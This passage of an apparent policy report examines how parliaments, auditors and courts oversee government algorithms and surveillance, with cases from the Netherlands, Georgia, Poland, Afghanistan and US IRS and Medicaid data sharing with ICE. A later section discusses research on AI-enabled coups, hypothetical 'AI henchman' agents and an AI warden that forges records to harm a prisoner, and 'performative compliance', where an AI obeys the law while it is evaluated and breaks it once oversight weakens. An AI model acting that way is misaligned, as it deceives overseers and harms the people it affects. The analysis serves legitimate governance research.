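Parliaments, audit offices and data protection authorities can act on what reporters uncover, and they can also inspect a system that nobody has complained about. A parliament can refuse to fund a system or to pass the law it needs. After launch, it can summon ministers and officials, open an inquiry or change the law. An audit office can read contracts, logs and internal evaluations and publish what it finds, but it usually cannot order an agency to stop. A data protection authority often can, and in the European Union, for example, it can ban an agency from processing personal data. It has much less power over a policy that is lawful but harmful, such as the Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit.

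These powers are of little use if overseers do not know that a system exists. A city council may approve a budget for "digital services" without realising that it includes a fraud model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, warned that public bodies' use of algorithms too often escapes the normal process by which elected representatives set policy and check the results. Its evidence came mainly from municipalities. It recommended regular independent checks and giving representatives more time and independent expert help.

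### Routine inspection and waiting for complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, then step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because other people do the searching and the complaints point to problems that voters care about.

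Oversight that relies on complaints works only if the people harmed can tell that something is wrong. Suppose a welfare agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and wrongs 500 people. If one in 100 of them suspects that software was responsible, and one in 20 of those complains to an overseer, the overseer receives one complaint every four months, and it will probably look like a clerical mistake. An auditor who checks 60 of the month's decisions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful decision (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) and will find three on average. If the three mistakes are similar, the auditor has good reason to examine the software.

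Random checks work less well against misuse, which can be serious even when it is rare. If police add 50 activists to a watchlist of 10,000 people, a random sample of 60 entries has only a 26% chance of including even one of them. An auditor would do better to compare the whole list with the court orders that are supposed to justify it, as investigators did with the search records in Buenos Aires.

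### Experiments with audits in Indonesia and Brazil

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) provides good experimental evidence on whether routine inspection changes officials' behaviour, although it concerns public money rather than software. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with a government grant. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly inspect the project. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

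Olken also tested community monitoring. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and others received invitations with anonymous comment forms. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared these estimates with the official accounts.

| Measure | Spending missing without it | Spending missing with it | Probability of so large an effect by chance |
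|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | 6% |
| Invitations through neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 22.2% | 47% |
| Invitations through schools | 25.2% | 23.9% | 85% |
| Invitations and comment forms through neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 27.8% | 48% |
| Invitations and comment forms through schools | 25.2% | 17.9% | 9% |

When villages were certain to be audited, missing spending fell by about 30%. An audit cost US$335 per village and prevented about US$468 of theft. Inviting villagers to monitor spending raised attendance at the meetings by about 40% but had little effect on missing spending on average. The invitations reduced missing labour payments because villagers were protecting their own wages, but villagers had less reason to spend time checking sand and gravel, since the benefit was shared by everyone.

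The comment forms seem to have worked only when schools distributed them, because then village officials could not pass them to their own supporters. This result is uncertain, but it suggests that a complaints system needs a channel that the officials people are complaining about do not control.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check for this.

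In Brazil, the lottery audits that cost corrupt mayors votes also reduced later corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. Mismanagement, such as incomplete forms or badly stored food, did not clearly change, with a plausible range from a 10% fall to a 6% rise.

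An audit also made a later police crackdown or conviction of the mayor 20% more likely, mainly in municipalities with a court. Avis and colleagues use a model of mayors' decisions to estimate that fear of legal penalties explains 72% of the fall in corruption. Corruption also fell by 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality that was audited, but only in places with a local AM radio station, where mayors were more likely to hear about the audits.

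The effect on career officials may be weaker. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that the only short-run improvement among bureaucrats was in managerial practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### How far this applies to software

In Brazil, fear of prosecution made mayors steal less but did not make their administrations more careful. This is discouraging because a faulty benefits formula is usually closer to mismanagement than to theft. Audits will probably do better at deterring deliberate misuse, since a police officer who runs a forbidden search for a journalist's face knows it is forbidden, and leaves a record if the system keeps proper logs.

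A software audit can help even if it deters no one. Olken's results suggest that in village road projects, the threat of an audit mattered more than anything the auditors corrected during construction. Each road is a separate project, whereas software repeats the same fault in thousands of cases, so an auditor who finds the fault and persuades the agency to fix it can protect everyone the system assesses afterwards.

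The main difficulty for auditors is finding out what the right decision would have been. Olken's engineers could measure the gravel in a road, but an auditor judging a means test such as Kenya's would need a survey of households that the formula has already assessed. Without one, the auditor can check only whether the agency followed procedure, and may not notice that a well-documented system regularly makes wrong decisions.

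### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) developed its own criteria for government algorithms in 2021 because the government had none. Its full report groups them under governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics. The court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers systems in current use, selected according to their impact, their risk and the area of government. Because the auditors looked for risky systems, the failure rate they found does not apply to Dutch government software as a whole.

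Six of the nine government algorithms audited by the Netherlands Court of Audit did not meet basic requirements. The table gives the main reasons, as described in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

| What the algorithm helped to do | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Match traffic fines to number plates | Passed | None |
| Check benefit payments | Passed | None |
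| Decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed | None |
| Predict where and when crime will occur | Failed | Police did not check for bias |
| Assess passport photographs | Failed | Agency could not verify the results and had not assessed the effects on privacy |
| Check whether a migrant is already registered | Failed | No agreement on who was responsible for the outsourced system |
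| Award housing benefit | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Award pandemic support to businesses | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Assess state pension applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |

The medical fitness system made some decisions automatically and still passed, so automation alone did not cause a system to fail. The most common fault, found at six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This creates a risk of tampering and leaks but does not prove that anyone was harmed, and a pass does not prove that a system's decisions were right.

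The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The government's digital affairs minister promised to address the faults, but the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". Within a week, two members of parliament asked the justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), whether the crime prediction system might have discriminated. The police maintained that the separate law on police data did not require a privacy assessment for the system.

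The police later dropped the system without an announcement, according to a newspaper report that a member of parliament raised in February 2026. The justice minister, Van Weel (2026), replied the next month that the system had used data from past crime reports and had not collected any itself. The audit may have contributed to the decision, but without an announcement, residents of the neighbourhoods the system had marked as risky could not easily learn whether it had been biased.

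Oversight still had gaps even after this audit and the childcare benefits scandal. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and only 5% appeared in the public register.

### Georgia: unanswered complaints and an abolished authority

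Complaint-driven oversight can also fail when people know what has happened to them. In February 2025 the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association asked the Personal Data Protection Service, an authority set up in 2022, to examine the interior ministry's use of facial recognition against protesters. According to the Democracy Research Institute, the service never gave a substantive answer. It also did not respond to people who complained about camera surveillance or said the police had taken their devices.

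On 17 November 2025, Georgia's speaker of parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, announced that the Personal Data Protection Service and the Anti-Corruption Bureau would close. Parliament approved the closures a month later in a final vote of 78 to 1 (Parliament of Georgia, *The Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Personal Data Protection Service to be annulled*, 2025). The State Audit Office took over the functions of both bodies on 2 March 2026.

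Papuashvili said the aim was to make better use of state resources and review institutions that had existed in a "fragmented or externally imposed form", as Civil.ge's *Anti-Corruption Bureau to Be Abolished in 2026* reports. In 1TV's *SAO to assume functions of Personal Data Protection Service*, he argued that the audit office is more independent because the constitution establishes it. This argument has some merit on paper, because parliament had just shown that it could abolish the data protection service with an ordinary law. Auditors may also be well placed to examine the ministry's camera contracts.

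The Democracy Research Institute objects that the audit office was designed to check public finances, not to investigate surveillance or decide individual complaints. It also sees the service's abolition as a warning to the successor not to act independently. But the service had hardly acted independently, so closing it probably removed little real protection for protesters. The greater loss may come later, because a more determined director could have used the service's powers, and a future government will have to rebuild its specialist staff.

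The audit office also depends on parliament for resources. In May 2026, its deputy head presented its proposed 2027 budget and staff limit to a parliamentary committee and described its new duties, according to the Parliament of Georgia's *The Budget and Finance Committee Reviewed the State Audit Office’s 2027 Budget* (2026). The office's constitutional status will not help much if it cannot hire people who understand face-matching software, or if it leaves the lawyers' request unanswered, as its predecessor did.

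### Poland: a full inquiry after the government lost power

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought the phone spyware Pegasus in 2017, under a government led by the Law and Justice party (PiS). The authorities used it against hundreds of people, including political opponents, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). In January 2022, while PiS was still in power, the upper house (Senat), where the opposition had a majority, created a committee to investigate illegal surveillance. The committee, whose final report is *Raport końcowy z prac Komisji Nadzwyczajnej do spraw wyjaśnienia przypadków nielegalnej inwigilacji* (2023), could not compel witnesses to testify.

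A full inquiry began only after PiS lost power in December 2023. PAP's *Lower house sets up investigative commission on Pegasus spyware* reports that the lower house, the Sejm, voted for it the following month by 432 to 0, so many PiS members must have supported it.

#### Obstruction

In September 2024, three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal, all PiS appointees, ruled that the inquiry's remit was unconstitutional. According to TVP Info's *Ernest Bejda, były szef CBA, nie stawi się przed komisją śledczą*, their reason was that the Sejm had voted to create the inquiry without two PiS politicians, Mariusz Kamiński and Maciej Wąsik, whom it had barred from voting after their criminal convictions. The two had supervised the intelligence services in the PiS government, and the inquiry later held both politically responsible for the use of Pegasus.

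The inquiry's members said the ruling had no legal effect and carried on. A party that packs a court while in office can therefore obstruct an investigation after it has lost power. But the new majority set an awkward precedent by deciding for itself which ruling to ignore.

Some witnesses also refused to cooperate. Ernest Bejda, a former head of the Anti-Corruption Bureau, would not appear. Piotr Pogonowski, who had led the Internal Security Agency, missed three hearings before the authorities brought him to testify in December 2024, as Polskie Radio's *Poland’s Pegasus spyware inquiry panel to notify prosecutors about ex-intelligence chiefs* (2026) reports.

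#### Findings

The committee presented its report in October 2026, and the Sejm debated it on 1 December. PiS had always said that courts approved the use of Pegasus. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Magdalena Sroka, as saying that officials manipulated facts to get this approval. She named four targets, among them a judge, a prosecutor and the opposition politician Krzysztof Brejza, and said there had been no grounds for using Pegasus against any of them. If she is right, court approval offered them little protection because the judges relied on what the agency told them.

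The bureau did not fully control the spyware either. An Internal Security Agency analysis, reported in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026), found that only the manufacturer, NSO Group, controlled the server module that infected phones, and that the bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts. NSO could also access the data the bureau collected. According to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026), the justice minister did not say whether the company had used this access.

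#### Prosecutions

The committee sent prosecutors 11 notifications of suspected crimes. By December 2026, prosecutors had questioned 236 witnesses in three proceedings, recognised 44 victims and identified nine suspects, including former heads of the police, the Anti-Corruption Bureau and two intelligence services. The two former intelligence chiefs face up to three years in prison if convicted of allowing the use of Pegasus without security accreditation, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish ex-intelligence chiefs charged over Pegasus spyware* (2026).

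Prosecutors have also indicted Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, over the transfer of 25 million zlotys (about €6 million) to pay for Pegasus. Former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro fled to Hungary and then to the United States, and Poland has requested his extradition. Nine years after the purchase, neither Monroy nor Rzeczpospolita mentions a conviction.

Members of the governing coalition led this investigation of their rivals, and the PiS leader said most of his party's members would boycott the closed part of the Sejm debate. A parliamentary majority has a strong incentive to investigate the previous government but little incentive to investigate its own. Such inquiries deter misuse only if officials think their party may lose power and that they could then be convicted. The less likely this seems, the weaker the deterrent. In Georgia, where one party has governed since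 2012, officials have much less reason to fear a future inquiry.

### What makes an overseer effective

Secure tenure and a protected budget matter most when an overseer is about to cause trouble for the government. A fixed term does not protect a director if parliament can abolish the authority, as Georgia's parliament did, or if the executive can ignore the rules on removal. The dismissals of US inspectors general have made this second danger more prominent. Setting budgets for several years at a time would make it harder for a government to punish an overseer for a critical report.

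An overseer also needs its own technical staff. The Dutch passport agency could not check its supplier's algorithm, so an auditor without engineers would have had to rely on the supplier's claims about it. A small audit office can hire university researchers for a single review, but it still needs someone who knows what to ask them to test.

Legal access to an agency's records is not enough if the agency itself lacks access to the system. The Polish bureau, for example, could not have given an inspector the passwords because it did not have them. Governments therefore need to secure inspection rights, complete logs and administrator access in the purchase contract, because a supplier has much less reason to grant them once the government depends on its product.

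An overseer that can issue binding orders can make a reluctant government cooperate. Kenya's Ombudsman used this power to get reporters some details of the health insurance formula. The Dutch audit office can only recommend changes, so it relies on parliament and the press to put pressure on an agency that resists. But an overseer's powers have no effect if it is unwilling to use them, as Georgia's data protection service was.

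Where the government ignores orders and parliament does not press it to comply, access to records is probably the most valuable of these features. Evidence an overseer collects and keeps can still be useful years later, under a different government. The Polish inquiry relied partly on declassified documents showing that people inside two intelligence services had worried about the manufacturer's access to the data.

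## Inherited databases and the replacement of officials by software

Records can outlast the government that made them, which helped investigators in Poland. But a new government can also inherit its predecessor's databases, cameras and search tools. Parliaments and regulators usually approve a system based on how they expect the current government to use it under current rules, but the government and the rules can change while the system stays the same. In 2026, Hungary's new government inherited a broad police power to use facial recognition. Georgia's ruling party used software bought in 2013 against protesters more than a decade later.

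Software can also make a system more dangerous by replacing officials. Cutting off or arresting thousands of people used to require many officials, some of whom might have refused, delayed or told a journalist. If a program does their work, a leader needs fewer people to cooperate.

The risk from inheritance grows the longer a government keeps the data. Suppose a database has a 3% chance each year of passing to a government that would misuse it. Data kept for 20 years would then have a 46% chance of reaching such a government (1 − 0.97²⁰), compared with 6% for data kept for two years. The 3% is only an illustration, but assessing only the current government implicitly assumes that the chance is zero.

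### Biometric records left in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, foreign governments and international institutions helped build systems for identifying Afghans and paying public employees. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* lists iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, occupations, home addresses and relatives' names among the data they held. The US military also kept records on suspected terrorists and Afghans who helped its forces. Jordan News reported that, according to Privacy International, the United States had introduced biometric systems in Iraq and Afghanistan without first assessing their effect on human rights.

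The Taliban took control of the identity and payroll systems in August 2021. They also seized handheld American devices that store iris and fingerprint templates and can query larger databases. According to Biometric Update, a US special operations veteran thought the Taliban might need outside help to use the devices, perhaps from Pakistan.

The evidence that the Taliban have used the data to find people is much weaker. In 2022, Human Rights Watch concluded only that they "may have already used the data in some cases". A former Afghan military commander, quoted by the technology site Inverse, described a check on him that produced no match. His account is evidence that the Taliban tried to use the data, but the lack of a match could mean that he was not in the database, that the device could not reach it or that the operator made a mistake. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting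 biometric searches leaves data access unclear* called the Taliban's access to the data "far from clear".

People identified by a database search may be dead, in prison or too frightened to talk, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. The Taliban promised in 2021 not to take revenge on former soldiers and officials, but by mid-2023 the UN mission in Afghanistan had recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of them. These killings do not show that the databases were used, since neighbours and paper files can also identify a former soldier.

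The danger may increase as the Taliban become more capable. BBC journalists reported in early 2025 that the police in Kabul were using 90,000 cameras, compared with about 850 before the takeover. No evidence shows that these cameras use the old records. But fingerprints and irises change little over a lifetime, so data that the Taliban could not use in 2021 may become usable many years later.

### US tax and health records

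The United States government has used data collected for one purpose for another without a change of regime. People give their addresses to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to pay tax, and to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to get medical care. In 2025 the Trump administration began passing data from both to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people.

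#### How the tax agency matched 1.28 million requests

Several IRS officials quit over an information-sharing agreement that the IRS and ICE signed in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). ICE then sent the IRS a file with about 1.28 million names and asked for each person's last known address. The IRS matched the file against its own records and disclosed 47,289 addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

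US tax law lets investigators obtain a taxpayer's address for a criminal case unrelated to tax only if their request already includes the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS granted 47,289 requests. For about 90% of them, it matched the name and taxpayer number but did not compare the addresses. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postcode, and some fields contained the words "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the granted requests had an incomplete or insufficient address, which could still mean more than 2,000 people.

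The law also restricts disclosure to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, but a single ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 results. If clerks had spent ten minutes on each of the 1.28 million requests, the work would have occupied about 120 people for a year, and any of them could have noticed the missing addresses.

The administration argues that the law expressly allows the IRS to share addresses for criminal investigations. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the agreement itself was probably lawful. It rejected the argument that Congress never meant to allow address requests on such a scale, because it found the law's text clear. In September a panel of the same court found that the matching procedure the IRS used to carry out the agreement was probably unlawful. When the government objected that the order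 would hinder law enforcement, the judges replied that the government had "no legitimate interest in conducting criminal investigations in violation of the statute", as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports.

#### Medicaid data and a disputed court order

According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE*, ICE's policy since at least 2013 had been not to use Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. In June 2025 the health department gave ICE's parent department files on millions of patients. Fortune (2026) reported that a later agreement covered nearly 80 million. Twenty states sued over the data sharing.

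The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) blocked the transfers in August because the departments had apparently not considered that immigrants might avoid medical care. The administration argued that ICE may request data from other agencies for legitimate law enforcement. In December, Judge Vince Chhabria largely accepted this argument for basic details about people in the country unlawfully, such as their addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. He continued to block the transfer of medical records and of data on citizens and permanent residents.

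The following month, Medicaid officials improperly gave ICE data on millions of people. ICE passed the data to Palantir, a data analytics company, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir runs an app called ELITE that shows agents the addresses of people they may deport and a score for how likely each address is to be current. Palantir told NPR that the dataset was no longer on its systems.

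The states suspected a breach by March 2026. In April the government agreed to pause its use of the states' data until the judge clarified his order, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. U.S. Department of Health and Human*. On 3 September the judge extended the protection to people with valid visas, as Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports. He told the two sides to agree on protection for others in the country lawfully but temporarily.

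| Date | Data | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Medicaid | Blocked sharing of the suing states' data |
| November 2025 | Tax | Blocked further disclosures that did not strictly meet the legal conditions |
| December 2025 | Medicaid | Allowed basic details of people unlawfully present |
| 5 February 2026 | Tax | Barred ICE from using addresses it had already received |
| 24 February 2026 | Tax | Found the agreement itself probably lawful |
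| 3 September 2026 | Medicaid | Excluded people with valid visas |
| 8 September 2026 | Tax | Upheld the November order |

The courts acted quickly compared with the 52 months that Robodebt ran. A judge blocked the tax disclosures about three months after they began. But copying an address takes a second, so even a fast ruling mostly limits what happens afterward. In the Medicaid case, the government exceeded the judge's limits within weeks, and the states spent months trying to find out whose data it had shared.

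The government's appeal against the 5 February order reached another appeals court in October 2026. The judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

### Facial recognition by immigration agents

In 2025, ICE agents also began using old data in a new way, through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone in the street, and the app compares the face with government photographs, including those that border officers take of travellers. The news site 404 Media reported that the app could search about 200 million images. According to an internal document that the site published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

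The false match rate in the British police test was about 1 in 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 200 million photographs would produce about three false matches on average. ICE would need a stricter match threshold to avoid them.

The Department of Homeland Security says it uses the app lawfully to identify people. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. An agent could apparently disregard a birth certificate that showed otherwise. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago challenged the app's use in a wider lawsuit over immigration enforcement.

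### The removal of internal watchdogs

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. One was Christi Grimm of the health department, which handed over the Medicaid files five months later. The White House cited "changing priorities" for the dismissals. Grimm might not have stopped the transfer, but a successor who can also expect to be dismissed has less reason to try to stop one.

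By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken this law. She did not reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. This left one member, too few to open new investigations. The administration argued that the Constitution lets the president remove such officials at will. A district judge disagreed in May 2025, but in July an appeals court let the removals stand while it considered the case. The board would probably not have reviewed the tax or Medicaid transfers, since neither was a counterterrorism programme. Its weakness matters more for intelligence databases,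 which victims can rarely challenge because they don't know they are in them.

### Why rulers have needed cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that seizing power illegally has so far required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials process the orders and technicians keep the equipment running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle, especially if it were loyal to one leader instead of to the law or an institution. They also warn that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or that a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

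*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to everyday government. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its boss. A human official who gets an unlawful order has reasons to hesitate, such as conscience and the fear of prison, while an AI henchman would hesitate only if obeying might get its boss into trouble.

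An unlawful order is easier to keep secret when fewer officials are needed to carry it out. Suppose an order requires the help of 100 officials, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it. The probability that it stays secret is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If software replaces all but five of them, the probability rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

This calculation applies better to leaks than to refusals, because one leak can expose a plan, whereas a leader can often replace one official who refuses. The departures from the IRS, for example, did not prevent the transfer of addresses. Officials' decisions are also not independent. A leader who can choose five loyal people needs little help from software, and frightened colleagues may all stay silent.

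Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI much more capable than a program that matches tax records. But a government can automate finding people and processing their cases well before it can automate an army, which would also require machines that can use force. Chinese police departments, for instance, hired fewer officers after they bought facial recognition. Once software replaces officials, the few engineers who remain may have more power to obstruct an order than any clerk had, which gives a leader a strong reason to choose them for loyalty.

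### How often officials overrule software

Keeping an official in the process preserves the possibility of refusal only if the official sometimes refuses. Starting in 2014, Polish employment offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks changed the program's result in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spanish police have kept the risk level calculated by VioGén, a program for domestic violence cases, about 95% of the time.

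Officials should accept correct results, so a low rate of changes to the software's results does not in itself show blind trust. Officials may also leave a result unchanged because they lack the time to check it or must justify any change in writing, as in Telangana, where officials trusted a false match over a family's own account. It is more informative to compare how officials respond to correct and incorrect results.

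*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania that used a program to score calls about possible neglect. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family and could form their own view.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic minorities. The civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern, but they took part after the childcare benefits scandal had made the danger well known.

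Officials can therefore catch errors if they have their own evidence and permission to act on it. An ICE agent who has been told to treat a match as definitive has neither. None of these studies tested whether officials would resist deliberate misuse. Officials who spot a wrong score help their agency do its work, but they may lose their jobs if they refuse an unlawful order.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

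O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the refusal into the software. A law-following AI would serve its user but refuse to break the law, even when told to or when doing so would help achieve a lawful goal. They would require AI agents to meet this standard before being deployed in sensitive government work. Punishment after the fact does too little to deter governments, because officials often have legal immunity and the state may pay the damages they owe.

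One example is a hypothetical prison run by an AI warden. To punish a disrespectful prisoner, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. If a human warden in the United States did this, the prisoner could sue the warden. With an AI warden, the prisoner would get nothing, because the AI is not a person under the relevant statute, the medical staff were deceived, and in some states the government itself is immune.

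#### Who decides what the law is

A law-following AI needs a way to decide what the law requires, and each option gives power to someone. An AI that relied on its own reading could reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it in every office at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would rule. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The prediction would also have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of a bribe or a presidential pardon.

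In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If a government AI had to accept these interpretations, the president could define the limits on the president's own orders, but an AI that rejected them might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI should have to accept them. They also would not let a single judge change the behaviour of every government AI, and suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

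In the tax case, such a system could easily have rejected a request with "Unknown Address" in the address field, but it would have had more difficulty judging whether the agreement as a whole was lawful. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an AI should follow the literal text of a law or its purpose. An AI that followed the text would probably have accepted the agreement, as the appeals court did in February 2026, while one that gave more weight to the law's purpose of protecting taxpayer privacy might have refused.

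#### Where the law itself is the problem

Law-following AI offers less protection where a government controls both parliament and the courts. In Georgia, such a system could have helped fine people for wearing masks, because parliament had banned masks at protests. A system that predicted court rulings would have learned that Georgian judges accept police identifications without question. A law-following AI might still refuse to help with secret killings or forged evidence, because few governments openly legalize them. Its designers could tell it to follow the constitution or human rights treaties over ordinary statutes, but a government that wants obedience would have little reason to buy that version.

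The AI must also keep following the law after it passes its tests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an AI obeys the law under evaluation and breaks it when oversight weakens. A government could also retrain a model after an inspector has approved it, unless someone else controls the updates.

### Records, bribes and willing officials

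Human officials are an unreliable safeguard, and replacing those who would have obeyed anyway removes little protection. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that received orders in 1942 to shoot Jewish civilians in the Polish village of Józefów. The commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Others dropped out once the shooting had started, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Robodebt needed no violence or fear, and officials defended it for years despite legal advice against it.

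Software also leaves evidence that a spoken order does not. ICE's request survived as a data file, so the IRS could later count the addresses it had disclosed and find the defective requests. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that when a government lawyer denied that the lawsuit challenged how the programme worked in practice, Judge Patricia Millett called a document describing the matching procedure "exhibit A". But the IRS disclosed its mistakes while defending several lawsuits. A ruler who faces none can keep the logs secret or delete them, though copies held by another institution would be harder to destroy.

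Automation can also reduce petty corruption, because a clerk who no longer handles the money cannot demand a share of it. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied a randomised introduction of biometric payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, in areas with about 19 million people. In the state's public employment scheme, payments became faster and officials stole less, and access to the scheme did not get worse. The cards confirmed the identity of people already entitled to payment but did not decide who was entitled, so the result provides little evidence about systems like Telangana's that remove people from a programme.

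The freedom that lets a clerk demand a bribe also lets the clerk delay an unjust order, and how much is lost by removing it depends on the job. A government loses little useful resistance when it automates wage payments, since officials seldom have a good reason to withhold earned wages. It loses much more when it automates decisions about whom to arrest or deport, because an official's doubts may be the last check before someone is harmed.

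## Which procedural safeguards work without strong enforcement

A government can adopt a procedure, such as an impact assessment or a right of appeal, much faster than anyone can build an independent court, so procedures have spread widely. *Promoting Justice in the Age of AI* (Dhru, 2026), a policy brief for the German development agency GIZ, cites more than 1,300 initiatives to regulate AI in 80 countries and international organisations. Some of these are not laws, and governments do not fully enforce all of them.

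Three questions help to predict whether a procedure will work where enforcement is weak:

1. Who must act for it to work?
2. Can the executive switch that actor off, for example through dismissal, budget cuts or overwork?
3. Would outsiders notice if it failed?

The table applies them to seven common safeguards, assuming an executive that controls most appointments and budgets.

| Safeguard | Who must act | Can the executive switch that actor off? | Would outsiders notice a failure? |
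|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The agency that wants the system | Yes, it is part of the executive | They may notice a missing assessment, but rarely a careless one |
| Public register of algorithms | Every agency that uses AI | Yes | Only if they already know of a system that is missing |
| Human review | The official handling the case | Yes, through workload, targets or orders | Rarely |
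| Notice with reasons | The agency, then the person affected | The agency, yes; the person, much less easily | Yes, because many people hold the letters |
| Appeal | The person affected and an adjudicator | The adjudicator, often | Partly, if someone publishes the outcomes |
| Independent audit | An auditor with access to the system | Yes, by choosing the auditor or refusing access | Yes, if a scheduled report does not appear |
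| Data protection law | A regulator or court | Often | People whose complaints go unanswered would |

Five of the seven safeguards depend entirely on people the executive employs or can influence. The other two, notice and appeals, also rely on the person affected, who has a strong interest in a correct decision but usually little time or money.

### Impact assessments

Before launching a system, an agency prepares an impact assessment, which is a forecast of the harm the system could do. Canada's federal government has required one for automated decisions since 2019. The assessment is a questionnaire that in 2024 had 51 questions on risk and 34 on ways to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. For systems at the second level or above, the department must also publish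 a review by outside experts before launch (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

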